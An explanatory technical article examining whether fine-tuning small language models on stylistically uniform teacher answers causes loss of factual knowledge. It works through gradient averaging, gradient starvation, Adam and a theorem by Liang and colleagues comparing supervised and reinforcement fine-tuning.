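# Fine-tuning on stylistically uniform data and the loss of knowledge in small language models

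## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Small language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of general text supplies most of a model's factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of example answers, often all written by a single larger model. "Small" here means up to about 10 billion parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts.

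A developer might fine-tune a model of about one billion parameters on several thousand answers written in a uniform style. The questions cover cooking, tax and Python, but every answer restates the question, gives a bulleted list and closes with a summary that begins "Overall". Afterwards the model writes neat answers in exactly this format, but it gets fewer old factual questions right than before. A common explanation is that the shared style dominates the training signal, so the model learns little from the varied content and training overwrites older knowledge.

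Small language models can lose knowledge during fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers from a stronger model. After training, the model's preferred rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Kaplan and colleagues attribute such losses to new facts in the training data rather than to its style, so this example shows that the loss occurs but doesn't test the common explanation that uniform style causes it.

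### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training shows the model a question x and an example answer y, and checks at each position how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average over the answer's T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

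A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula applies the same weight to style and content tokens, whether the token is the word "Overall", a date or a dosage.

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At the model's output, the gradient for each candidate token is the model's probability for that token, minus one if it is the token in the example. A token in the example that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 therefore produces almost no gradient, while one the model gave a low probability produces a large one.

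Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix, which has about 4.2 million entries, a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 32,768 trainable parameters, less than 1% as many.

The teacher is the model that wrote the training answers, and the student is the model that learns from them. Off-model data are answers written by a model other than the student, which might have phrased the same facts differently.

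### Style and content

Style is the phrasing, layout, tone and length of an answer, and content is what the answer asserts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 2+2, which may reply "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". All three replies belong to the same class of meaning, and style is the choice among them. A dataset is stylistically homogeneous when its answers vary little in style, however much their content varies.

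*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of style, which covers both linguistic form (function words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout) and "instructional surprisal", or how unexpected a response is given the instruction. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5-turbo predictably answers a question about sorting algorithms with merge sort or quicksort, while a human might mention the obscure StoogeSort. Under the narrower definition, the choice of algorithm is content, so a finding about "style consistency" in *SCAR*'s sense may partly be about consistent content.

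Even the narrower definition fails for answer length. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on new facts, using training answers that averaged about 30 tokens. The models' typical solutions to mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42. Cutting a polite preamble changes only style, but a solution without its working makes fewer assertions and lacks intermediate results that the model could have used in later steps. The order of reasoning steps raises the same difficulty. An answer may assert the same things whether its conclusion comes first or last, but if the conclusion comes first, the model must produce it before writing any of the working.

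Sorting individual words does not cleanly separate content from form. Li and colleagues treated nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content and most other words as form, and they acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. Such a rule can count "before" and "after" as form, even though swapping them can reverse the stated order of two historical events.

### How alike the training answers are

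The simplest way to measure stylistic uniformity is to compute one number for each answer and see how much it varies across the dataset. One such number is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Li and colleagues computed this ratio for the function words in answers to coding questions and found a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points for human-written answers and 8.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo's.

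Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues compared answers to a set of general questions, after removing the examples in which rewording changed perplexity a lot. The standard deviation of perplexity was 1.53 for human answers, 1.52 for the same answers reworded by GPT-3.5-turbo, and 0.64 for GPT-3.5-turbo's own answers. This suggests that perplexity depends more on an answer's content than on its wording, although part of the stability under rewording comes from the filter. Without the filter, the standard deviations were 8.01 for the human answers, 5.86 for the reworded ones and 3.61 for the model's own.

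Two answers can have the same type-token ratio without a word in common, so a small spread doesn't show that the answers are similar. Other measures compare the texts directly. Self-BLEU scores the overlap of short word sequences between pairs of answers, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also recommends a method that takes less computation, which is to join all the texts, compress them with an ordinary program such as gzip, and measure how much the file shrinks, since repetitive text shrinks more. Running the same procedure on parts of speech instead of words reveals repeated sentence patterns even where the vocabulary differs. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) counts such patterns directly, using the share of texts that contain a recurring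 template and the number of templates relative to text length.

On many of these scores, longer texts tend to look more repetitive, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns against any conclusion that ignores length. A dataset of long answers from one teacher may therefore look more uniform than it is.

Varying the questions in a dataset does not make up for answers that are all in one style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assembled a dataset in which each user query had a BLEU similarity of only 8% to its nearest neighbour, compared with 61% in an older instruction collection. But ChatGPT wrote all the answers, and the imitation models, which were trained on them to copy ChatGPT's behaviour, picked up its confident, well-structured style.

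### How much a model knows

Stored knowledge is the set of facts that a model can recall from its weights without consulting a document. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested it with what they called closed-book question answering. They gave the T5 model questions from sets such as Natural Questions (real web queries with answers in Wikipedia) without the article. T5 answered 25.9% correctly at 220 million parameters and 32.6% at 11 billion. Withholding the article matters most for small models. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a relevant passage raised accuracy at every model size, with the largest relative gains in the smallest models, so an open-book score would hide many of the gaps in a small model's stored knowledge.

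MMLU, the other usual measure, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to score such questions. One shows the model lettered options and checks which letter it predicts. The other computes the probability of each answer's full text and picks the most probable, which suits smaller base models that cannot yet handle the lettered format. Neither method requires the model to compose an answer.

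A model's multiple-choice score and its free answers can disagree, partly because picking out a correct answer is easier than producing one and the options themselves give hints. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer MMLU from the options alone, and it reached 39%, where guessing gives 25%. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put the same news questions to six commercial chatbots in both formats, and accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average without the options. Those chatbots could search the web, so the drop reflects the question format rather than stored knowledge.

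Free-form answers can be marked wrong for their style alone. Natural Questions normally scores answers by exact match against a list of accepted answers. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that had been marked wrong this way and found 20 that differed from an accepted answer only in phrasing, such as "April 15th" for "April 15". A student model that has just learned to put every fact in a full sentence could therefore lose points without losing any knowledge.

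Shi and colleagues found that the two kinds of score can diverge widely after fine-tuning. MMLU, which they scored by the likelihood of the options, changed by only 0.4 points on average, while four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35. On one of these, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the share of answers from which the grading program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%. The written tests covered instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code rather than factual recall, so these results don't establish that the knowledge was intact and only the format had changed. Asking the same factual questions in both formats before and after tuning would give a cleaner comparison.

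### Forgetting old content and failing to learn new content

The common explanation conflates the student's failure to learn new content with its loss of old content. The loss of old abilities has long been studied as catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Within five learning trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and soon to zero. The usual explanation for this forgetting, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) repeats for modern networks, is that the tasks share weights, so training on the later task changes weights that the earlier one needs.

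Kaplan and colleagues separate the two failures with three sets of questions. The first set covers facts that the model already knew and sees again in training, and accuracy on it shows whether the model has learned the question-and-answer format. The second covers facts the model did not already know, and accuracy on it measures new learning. The third is a held-out set of known facts that do not appear in training, and a drop in accuracy on it indicates forgetting.

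Reporting only one of these quantities can mislead. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, full fine-tuning raised correct answers about the new facts by 15.2 points and lowered general benchmark scores by 28.1. LoRA lowered benchmark scores by only 13.7 points, but it raised correct answers about the new facts by only 5.1. The smaller drop may be partly because LoRA learned less.

The measured loss also depends on the starting point. Liang and colleagues follow a common convention and measure forgetting from the best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint. In the Alpaca example, the final score was about 2.5 points below the untuned model's and 7.4 points below the highest score in any of the runs Kaplan and colleagues compared. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things.

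### Four propositions

Failing to learn new content would not by itself damage a model's knowledge of old facts. For that to happen, the weight changes that teach the style must also disturb weights that the old facts depend on. The explanation therefore contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

1. A shared style dominates the update. Testing this means splitting the gradient, or the resulting change in token probabilities, into a style part and a content part. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) assumes that something close to this is possible: its training method uses pairs of better and worse answers, and weights the pairs so that the style gradients cancel and the factual ones remain. The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which fine-tuning mainly selects a format for knowledge that pretraining supplied, is friendly to this proposition but gives no reason to expect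 old facts to disappear.

2. That update damages old knowledge. The right comparison trains the same student on two datasets with the same facts and different amounts of stylistic variety, then tests facts that appear in neither. A drop after ordinary fine-tuning is not enough, since unfamiliar facts or a teacher whose wording is foreign to the student could also cause it.

3. Small models suffer more. This calls for the same data and comparable training at several sizes, and for a loss relative to what each model knew at the start. A small model has fewer facts to lose, so equal drops in percentage points can hide unequal damage.

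4. Varied data prevents the damage. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that answers from several source models helped to preserve the breadth of a student's output, but breadth of output is not recall of old facts. Li and colleagues, for their part, found that among datasets of similar quality the more consistent ones produced better students on coding and open-ended questions, so variety may have a price even if it does protect knowledge.

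## Why a shared style dominates the averaged gradient

A training step follows the average gradient over many examples. Averaging keeps what the gradients have in common and dilutes what is particular to each. If all the answers share a style but differ in content, the average therefore favours style.

### The calculation

Take a dataset of N answers, all in one style, and write the gradient for answer i as

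gᵢ = s + cᵢ

Here s is the part that every answer shares because of its style, and cᵢ is the part due to that answer's own content. The length of s, written |s|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, one per weight. We assume that the content parts all have the same length, |c|, and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another and to s, so a small step toward learning one fact neither helps nor hurts learning any other.

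The average gradient is then

ḡ = s + (1/N) × Σ cᵢ

Averaging the gradients of N examples leaves the style part unchanged because all the examples share it. If the content parts are orthogonal and each has length |c|, they sum to a vector of length |c| × √N by Pythagoras's theorem, and dividing by N gives an average content part of length |c|/√N.

If |s| = 1 and |c| = 3, content is three times as strong as style in each answer. With N = 1,000, the content part of the average is 3/√1000, or about 0.095, while the style part is still 1. Style is therefore about ten times as strong as content in the average.

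The effect on each answer's loss is even more lopsided. A small step lowers the loss on answer i in proportion to the dot product of gᵢ and ḡ, which is |s|² + |c|²/N, or 1 + 0.009, so more than 99% of the improvement comes from style. The two terms would be equal if there were only nine answers.

In practice, each training step uses a small batch rather than the whole dataset. In a batch of 32, the content part is 3/√32, or about 0.53, so content makes up much more of a single step. But as long as the gradients stay roughly constant, a full pass through the data has the same outcome. One pass through 1,000 answers takes about 31 batches. Their style parts point the same way and add up to about 31, while their content parts are orthogonal and add up to only about 3, so the ratio of content to style is again 0.095.

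Suppose the 1,000 answers come in 25 equally common styles, each with its own orthogonal gradient of length 1. The style part of the average shrinks from 1 to 1/√25, or 0.2. It is still about twice the content part, because each style appears in 40 answers and each fact in only one. The two parts would be equal with about 111 styles.

In this calculation, s stands for anything the answers share, including features other than style. A thousand answers about Python, for example, also share a topic and a programming language. Repeating content also increases its part of the average. If the 1,000 answers cover only 20 facts, with 50 answers for each, the content part is 3/√20, or about 0.67. The calculation therefore predicts that training favours whatever is common in the data, and in a dataset with one teacher and many subjects, style is the most common feature.

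### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed the same mechanism to explain why neural networks generalize to data outside their training set. On this hypothesis, similar examples have similar gradients, and the sum of the gradients is strongest in the directions where they agree. If two examples' gradients each consist of a shared part and a part unique to that example, the sum contains the shared part twice and each unique part once. Weights move in proportion to the gradient, so training favours changes that benefit many examples at once.

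This hypothesis is hard to test directly because which examples count as similar changes as the network learns. Chatterjee instead made the examples less alike by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the images in MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. As predicted, the network learned more slowly with more shuffling, and it learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones.

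A second experiment clipped the most extreme of the 100 gradients in each training batch, separately for each weight, so that one or two unusual examples could no longer move a weight very far. When at least two gradients were clipped at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of images with correct labels, so the network had largely stopped memorizing wrong labels. A wrong label is much like an isolated fact, such as the date of an obscure battle, because no other example helps the network learn it.

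In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) work through a small case that matches the calculation above. Each of four training examples has one feature of its own and one shared by all four. In the average gradient, the shared feature is four times as strong as any individual feature, and the four individual features combined have half the length of the shared one, as 1/√4 predicts.

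They also measured how much gradients agree in real networks. They divided the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiplied by the number of examples. The result is 1 if all the gradients are orthogonal and equals the number of examples if they are identical, so it is roughly the number of examples that benefit from a training step that fits any one of them. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, it peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 photographs. When random noise replaced the photographs, it usually stayed below 5.

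These figures suggest some caution about the choice of |s| = 1 and |c| = 3, which would give a value of about 101 for only 1,000 answers. In the same two-part model, a value of 40 for 50,000 examples implies a content part about 36 times as long as the shared part. The shared part would still dominate an average over the full sample by about six to one, but in a batch of 32 the content part would dominate by about the same ratio. Answers from one teacher are presumably much more alike than photographs of different objects, so the shared part is probably larger in fine-tuning, but how much larger has to be measured.

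A single figure for a whole network can also mislead. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that the measure reached 40 in AlexNet, an older image network, even on random noise, although the gradients in the first layer were almost orthogonal.

### Gradient starvation

Averaging explains why a network might learn a shared feature first. Research on gradient starvation goes further and shows that learning one feature can stop a network from learning others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term and proved a simple case. Every example of a class contains one feature, a fraction λ of them also contain a second, and each feature is a perfect sign of the class. Training stops when the network is confident of every example in the class to a level of 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, its confidence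 in an example that has only the second feature is then at most

1 / (1 + exp(−λ × log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If a tenth of the examples contain the second feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. The model has already removed most of the error by learning the common feature, so little gradient remains for learning the rarer one.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. It classified 100% of similarly altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

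*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves more generally that, in a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled, making the stronger feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. In one of the paper's experiments, on coloured digits, a digit's colour usually matched its label during training but usually indicated the wrong label at test time. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming extremely confident on the basis of colour alone, raised this to 68.4%. With the penalty, the network learned the digits' shapes as well as their colour.

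The paper also describes a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training error by learning to follow the arrows. Once it does, it has no error left to learn chess from.

Brightness and whiskers both predict the same label, so learning one removes the error needed to learn the other. Fine-tuning on uniform answers differs from these cases because style and content mostly determine different tokens. A student that has learned to begin its last sentence with "Overall" is no better at predicting the year 1648 two sentences earlier, and the loss on that year stays high until the student learns the fact. Starvation could occur where style predicts the content itself. For example, if a teacher answers nearly every yes-or-no question with "Yes", a student can remove most of the error on that word without learning the facts behind it. Such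 cases are a small part of what the common explanation is meant to cover.

### The pull of style fades

The calculation also applies only at the start of training, because a token's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict it. When the probability of "Overall" rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the size of its gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

Suppose the style part of the average starts at 1 and falls in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the style tokens, while the content part stays at 0.095. Content then makes up most of each update once p passes about 0.9. In a batch of 32, where the content part is 0.53, this happens once p passes about 0.47.

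The shared pull of a style fades even when the style isn't perfectly uniform. If 70% of the answers end with a summary, the pull disappears when the model gives a summary a probability of 0.7, because the upward pushes from answers with a summary then balance the downward pushes from those without. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured a similar pattern on real photographs, where agreement between gradients rose from about 1 to its peak within the first few passes through the data, then returned to about 1 by the end of training.

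In a few hundred steps, a model may therefore learn mostly style, and it needs many passes over the same answers to learn the content too. The weights also move only a limited distance in the style direction, because the movement nearly stops once the model has learned the style.

If the student already writes in the teacher's style, it gives the style tokens high probability from the first step, so s is close to zero however uniform the dataset is. A thousand uniform answers in the student's own style could change the student less than a thousand answers in 25 styles it has never used. Uniformity makes the style gradients add up, but the size of each one depends on how much the teacher's style differs from the student's. An experiment that replaces one teacher with several can change both the uniformity of the data and its distance from the student's style, and either could explain a difference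 in the results.

### Adam changes the arithmetic

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with small but steady gradients then moves about as fast as one with large steady gradients.

How much this helps content depends on where the network stores it. At one extreme, a single weight could carry the style, and each of the 1,000 answers could have a separate weight for its content. With batches of 32, plain gradient descent would move each content weight only 0.003 times as far as the style weight in one pass. Adam would move it roughly 0.18 times as far, because Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, which is small for a weight that has a gradient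 in only one of about 31 steps. The combined movement of all the content weights would then be larger than that of the style weight.

At the other extreme, every weight could carry style and content in the same proportion. Adam would then divide both by the same number and leave their ratio unchanged. Real networks are probably somewhere in between, so 0.095 is not a prediction for any training run with Adam. Adam also does not reliably prevent starvation. In the simplest example in *Gradient Starvation*, a network separates two groups of points by their horizontal position and ignores their vertical position, and switching to Adam did not change this.

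### Teaching a tone and teaching facts

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025), a large study of fine-tuning, shows how different the results for style and content can be. The researchers rewrote 1,500 short conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and used LoRA to train a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on each tone, with roughly 500 to 700 conversations per training set. Another model then matched ten answers to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy.

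For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its original training data ended. Both experiments made 40 passes over their data. The model correctly answered only 11% of questions about specific facts from the articles, such as the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a particular day.

The two kinds of learning took place in separate training runs, so the result is weaker support for the dominance of style than it appears. The Wikipedia model was not also learning to be sarcastic, so competition from a taught tone can't explain its low score. The experiment shows that a tone is easy to learn and hundreds of facts are hard, which would be true even if neither interfered with the other.

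Zhao and colleagues do not treat style as a special category. They point to four differences between their two experiments:

- **Amount of information.** They estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits, enough to pick one option out of 32, while the articles contain hundreds of separate facts.
- **Type of information.** The tone experiment taught emotions, and the articles contained many dates and statistics.
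- **Format of the training data.** The tone data were conversations, and the facts came in long articles.
- **Match between training and test.** The tone test resembled the training conversations, whereas the factual test put exam questions to a model trained on articles.

They then varied these factors in nearly 4,000 experiments. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Facts about a persona the model was to adopt were not significantly easier to learn than facts about real or fictional things, although one might expect a persona to be closer to style. They conclude that a real-world event is not fundamentally harder to teach than a writing style.

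This fits the averaging argument if that argument is about repetition. Every conversation in the sarcastic dataset teaches the same 5 bits, while a temperature reading may appear in only one sentence of one article. But averaging can't explain all the results. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though Zhao and colleagues increased the training text and the number of passes in proportion. Each fact received at least as much training as before, so something other than dilution, perhaps interference between the facts, must have contributed. The same patterns appeared in the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models are commercial frontier models, though, and a student with one or two billion parameters may behave differently.

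Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, separated the effects of fine-tuning on topic, style and facts within the same model. They fine-tuned models on text from specialized fields and tested them on passages that varied the topic, style or facts in a controlled way. Fine-tuning strongly shifted the probabilities the models assigned to different topics and styles. The models learned facts stably but slowly, and this took significant model capacity. This is better evidence that models learn style before facts, although the strong shift in topic again suggests that they learn anything the training texts share sooner, not just style.

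### From slow learning to forgetting

The argument so far concerns what a model learns from its new data. Style causes forgetting only if a step in the style direction also lowers the probability of old correct answers.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for how a step on one example changes the model's prediction for another. For a training example u, another example o and a learning rate η, the change is approximately

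Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η × A(xₒ) × K(xₒ, xᵤ) × G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

G is the gradient at the model's output for the training example, and it shrinks as the model learns. K measures how strongly the two examples depend on the same weights. It consists of dot products between the gradients of the model's raw scores for the two examples. A converts changes in those scores into changes in log probability.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. After a step on an image of a 4, the network gives a higher probability of "4" to other 4s. It also does this for some 9s, because the two digits look alike and K is large. Its predictions for images that look nothing like a 4 hardly change.

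In a language model, K depends on the answers as well as the questions, so training on one answer also raises the probability of answers that resemble it. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another. They also observed that two texts by the same language model can be closely related in this sense even when their meanings are unrelated. When one teacher writes all the answers in a dataset, a training step on almost any of them may therefore affect how the student responds to many unrelated questions.

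The common explanation holds only if the style direction s overlaps with directions that affect old facts. Let h be the gradient of the log probability of the correct answer to an old question. A training step moves the weights by −η × ḡ, so it changes that log probability by about −η × (h · ḡ). If h is orthogonal to s, the style part of the update has no first-order effect on the old fact, however large it is. If they overlap so that the style part makes the correct answer less likely, the damage adds up over successive steps, because s points the same way each time. The overlaps of h with thousands of unrelated content parts are more likely to differ in sign and partly cancel. A uniform style could therefore do more harm than varied content even if a single step on either did equal damage.

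But the overlap can also help. If a pretrained model was not trained on a question-and-answer format, learning the format may make it more likely to state facts it learned in pretraining. The overlap may help with some facts and hurt with others, and there is no general reason to expect a style's gradient to cause a loss of knowledge.

Research on forgetting offers some indirect evidence about such overlaps. *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studied which old examples a model forgets when it learns a new task. It predicted this forgetting with matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table from patterns in the known ones, and outperformed earlier methods that used trained language models. This suggests that different new tasks disturb old examples in related ways, as they would if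 much of the damage came from updates along a few common directions. The result doesn't identify those directions, which could reflect style, topic or the type of task.

Even a harmful overlap may not make the model answer incorrectly. A correct answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 is still the most likely one. The common explanation requires the style update to make some wrong answer more likely than the right one, which a formal result on style drift shows is possible under certain conditions. It also requires the fact to be gone from the model. However, researchers have found a constant bias in the activations of fine-tuned models, which could mean that the fact is still there but harder to reach.

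## A proof that fitting a teacher's style can cause wrong answers

Liang and colleagues prove, for a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly, that learning a teacher's style can by itself make a model answer wrongly even when every training answer is correct. They compare SFT with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) because language models tend to forget less under RFT. In RFT, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

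### The model

Each prompt is a yes-or-no question, represented by a vector x. The right answer is yes when z = u · x is positive and no when z is negative, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Each answer can be given by any of M tokens that differ only in style, such as "Yes" and "Correct" for yes, or "No" and "Incorrect" for no.

The model has a weight vector wₐ for each token a. The token's score is wₐ · x, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

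π(a | x) = exp(wₐ · x) / Σ exp(wⱼ · x)

The sum runs over all 2M tokens, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. Training changes only these weights, not x, which is like training only the last layer of a network.

All tasks share the direction u, so the rule for the right answer is the same in every task. The prompts of each task are normally distributed around a mean μ at right angles to u, so the mean reflects the kind of question but not its answer. Each task also has its own teacher, which always answers correctly but may favour some phrasings. ρ(a) is the probability that the teacher chooses token a when a's class is right.

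For a prompt x and a teacher's token a*, SFT with step size η changes each weight vector by

η × (1[a = a*] − π(a | x)) × x

where 1[a = a*] is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for the others. The RFT update is

η × π(a | x) × (R(a) − R̄) × x

Here the reward R(a) is 1 if token a is in the right class and 0 otherwise, and R̄ is the average reward under the model's current probabilities.

### Splitting the weights into meaning and style

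Let α₁ be the average weight vector of the yes tokens and α₀ that of the no tokens. Each token's weights are then its class average plus a deviation βₐ, which represents style. The model answers yes when

(α₁ − α₀) · x + max(βₐ · x over yes tokens) − max(βₐ · x over no tokens) > 0

The first term is the semantic part. If the style terms outweigh it and have the opposite sign, the model gives the wrong answer.

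Theorem 1 concerns the semantic part. Averaging the SFT update over a class removes the effect of which phrasing the teacher chose. The averaged update changes α₁ − α₀ by (2η/M) × (1 − P) × x when yes is right, and by the negative of this when no is right, where P is the model's total probability for the right class. RFT makes the same change multiplied by P, so for any given weights and prompt, it moves the semantic part in the same direction as SFT, but by less.

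Theorem 2 concerns style, starting from a model with no style preference (every β is zero). Under RFT, tokens in the same class have equal probabilities and equal rewards, so they receive identical updates and β stays at zero. Under SFT, the teacher's favourite token receives more than its share. Averaged over all prompts, its β changes by

η × (ρ(a) − 1/M) × (μ/2 ± u/√(2π))

with a plus sign for yes tokens and a minus sign for no tokens. The term in μ causes the trouble. It raises the favourite token's score on any prompt typical of the new task, whichever answer is right. As in the averaging argument, what the prompts share adds up and their random differences cancel.

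### A worked example

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional prompts (z, y) and two tokens per class. The new task's mean is (0, 3). When the answer is yes, the teacher writes "Yes" 99% of the time, and when it is no, the teacher writes "No" and "Incorrect" equally often. The yes tokens start with weights (0.5, 0) and the no tokens with (−0.5, 0), so the model answers every question correctly at first.

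One averaged SFT step of size 0.1 changes the weights of "Yes" to about (0.529, 0.074). "Correct" moves to (0.490, −0.074), and both no tokens move to (−0.510, 0). On the prompt (−0.1, 3), where the right answer is no, the scores change as follows:

| Token | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| "Correct" | −0.05 | −0.27 |
| "No" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

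The model now answers "Yes", although the teacher never gave that answer to a question like this one. The step was meant to raise "Yes" relative to "Correct" on prompts with a large y, but it also raised "Yes" relative to "No". At y = 3, the model is wrong whenever z lies between about −0.21 and 0, which happens on about 8% of prompts. At y = 2, the mean of y on the old task in this example, it is wrong on about 6%.

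### Theorem 3

The main theorem turns this example into a general result under three conditions:

- **Starting point.** SFT and RFT start from the same weights, which answer the old task perfectly and have no style preference.
- **New task.** The new task's mean μ is not zero, and the teacher's favourite phrase is more dominant in one class than in the other. The gap, Δρ, is the difference between the two favourites' probabilities. In the example it is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49.
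- **Population updates.** Each step averages over the whole distribution of prompts, not a sample. Training time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

RFT then makes no errors on either task, however long it runs. SFT has a positive error rate on both tasks at every training time up to a limit τ₀, which depends on M, Δρ and the length of μ.

The proof identifies a region where the SFT model must be wrong. If yes is the class with the more dominant favourite, the region contains the prompts for which no is right and y > κ|z|, where y is the prompt's coordinate along μ and

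κ = 4(m + 2τ) / (|μ| × Δρ × τ)

Here m is the initial length of α₁ − α₀, which measures how firmly the model separates the two answers. The region grows as κ shrinks, so it is larger when the gap in style preference is larger, the initial separation is weaker or, within the limit, training is longer. It contains more of the old task's prompts if the old task's mean points in the same direction as the new task's.

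The theorem proves that the effect exists, but the evidence that it can be large comes from simulation. In the two-dimensional example, τ₀ is about 0.0033, or three steps of size 0.001, and the guaranteed error on the old task at that point is only about 0.1%. When Liang and colleagues simulated longer training, the error rate rose to 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one near τ = 0.8.

### Simulations and controls

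Liang and colleagues also trained the model on eight tasks in a row, with 24-dimensional prompts, six tokens per class and strong, randomly chosen style preferences. They averaged each step over 10,000 fresh prompts to approximate population updates. RFT then produced no errors or forgetting, while SFT produced both at every learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.5. With only 25 prompts per task, RFT also produced errors, but fewer than SFT at every learning rate.

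Theorem 4 addresses this sampling noise with upper bounds on the expected squared size of the weights perpendicular to u. Those weights don't help the model find the right answer. If all the task means are zero, the bound for SFT is 16M times the bound for RFT, or 96 times with six tokens per class. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the expected squared size is larger, but in the simulations with 25 prompts, the squared size was about 10 to 100 times larger for SFT.

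Two controls support the proposed mechanism. Under population updates, the gap between SFT and RFT disappeared both when every task mean was set to zero and when the teachers chose evenly among the six phrasings. With 25 prompts per task, SFT still did worse than RFT in both controls.

Liang and colleagues call the teachers that choose evenly among phrasings "uniform", but these teachers' answers are as varied in style as the model allows, the opposite of a stylistically homogeneous dataset. The student also starts out with no preference among phrasings, so these teachers match its style exactly. The control therefore cannot show whether variety or a familiar style prevents forgetting. If the student had started with a strong preference for writing "Yes", an evenly choosing teacher would have changed its style weights too.

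RFT's perfect result also depends on averaging exactly over all possible answers, whereas reinforcement learning in practice usually samples a few. A single rewarded sample of "Yes" makes "Yes" more probable than "Correct", so some style preference develops by chance. In the simulations, sampling more answers brought the amount of forgetting closer to that of the exact version.

### Recovery with longer training

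In the two-dimensional example, the error rates eventually fell to 1.25% on the old task and 1.81% on the new one, after a million steps of size 0.001. Liang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, continued population training on the new task drives both error rates to zero.

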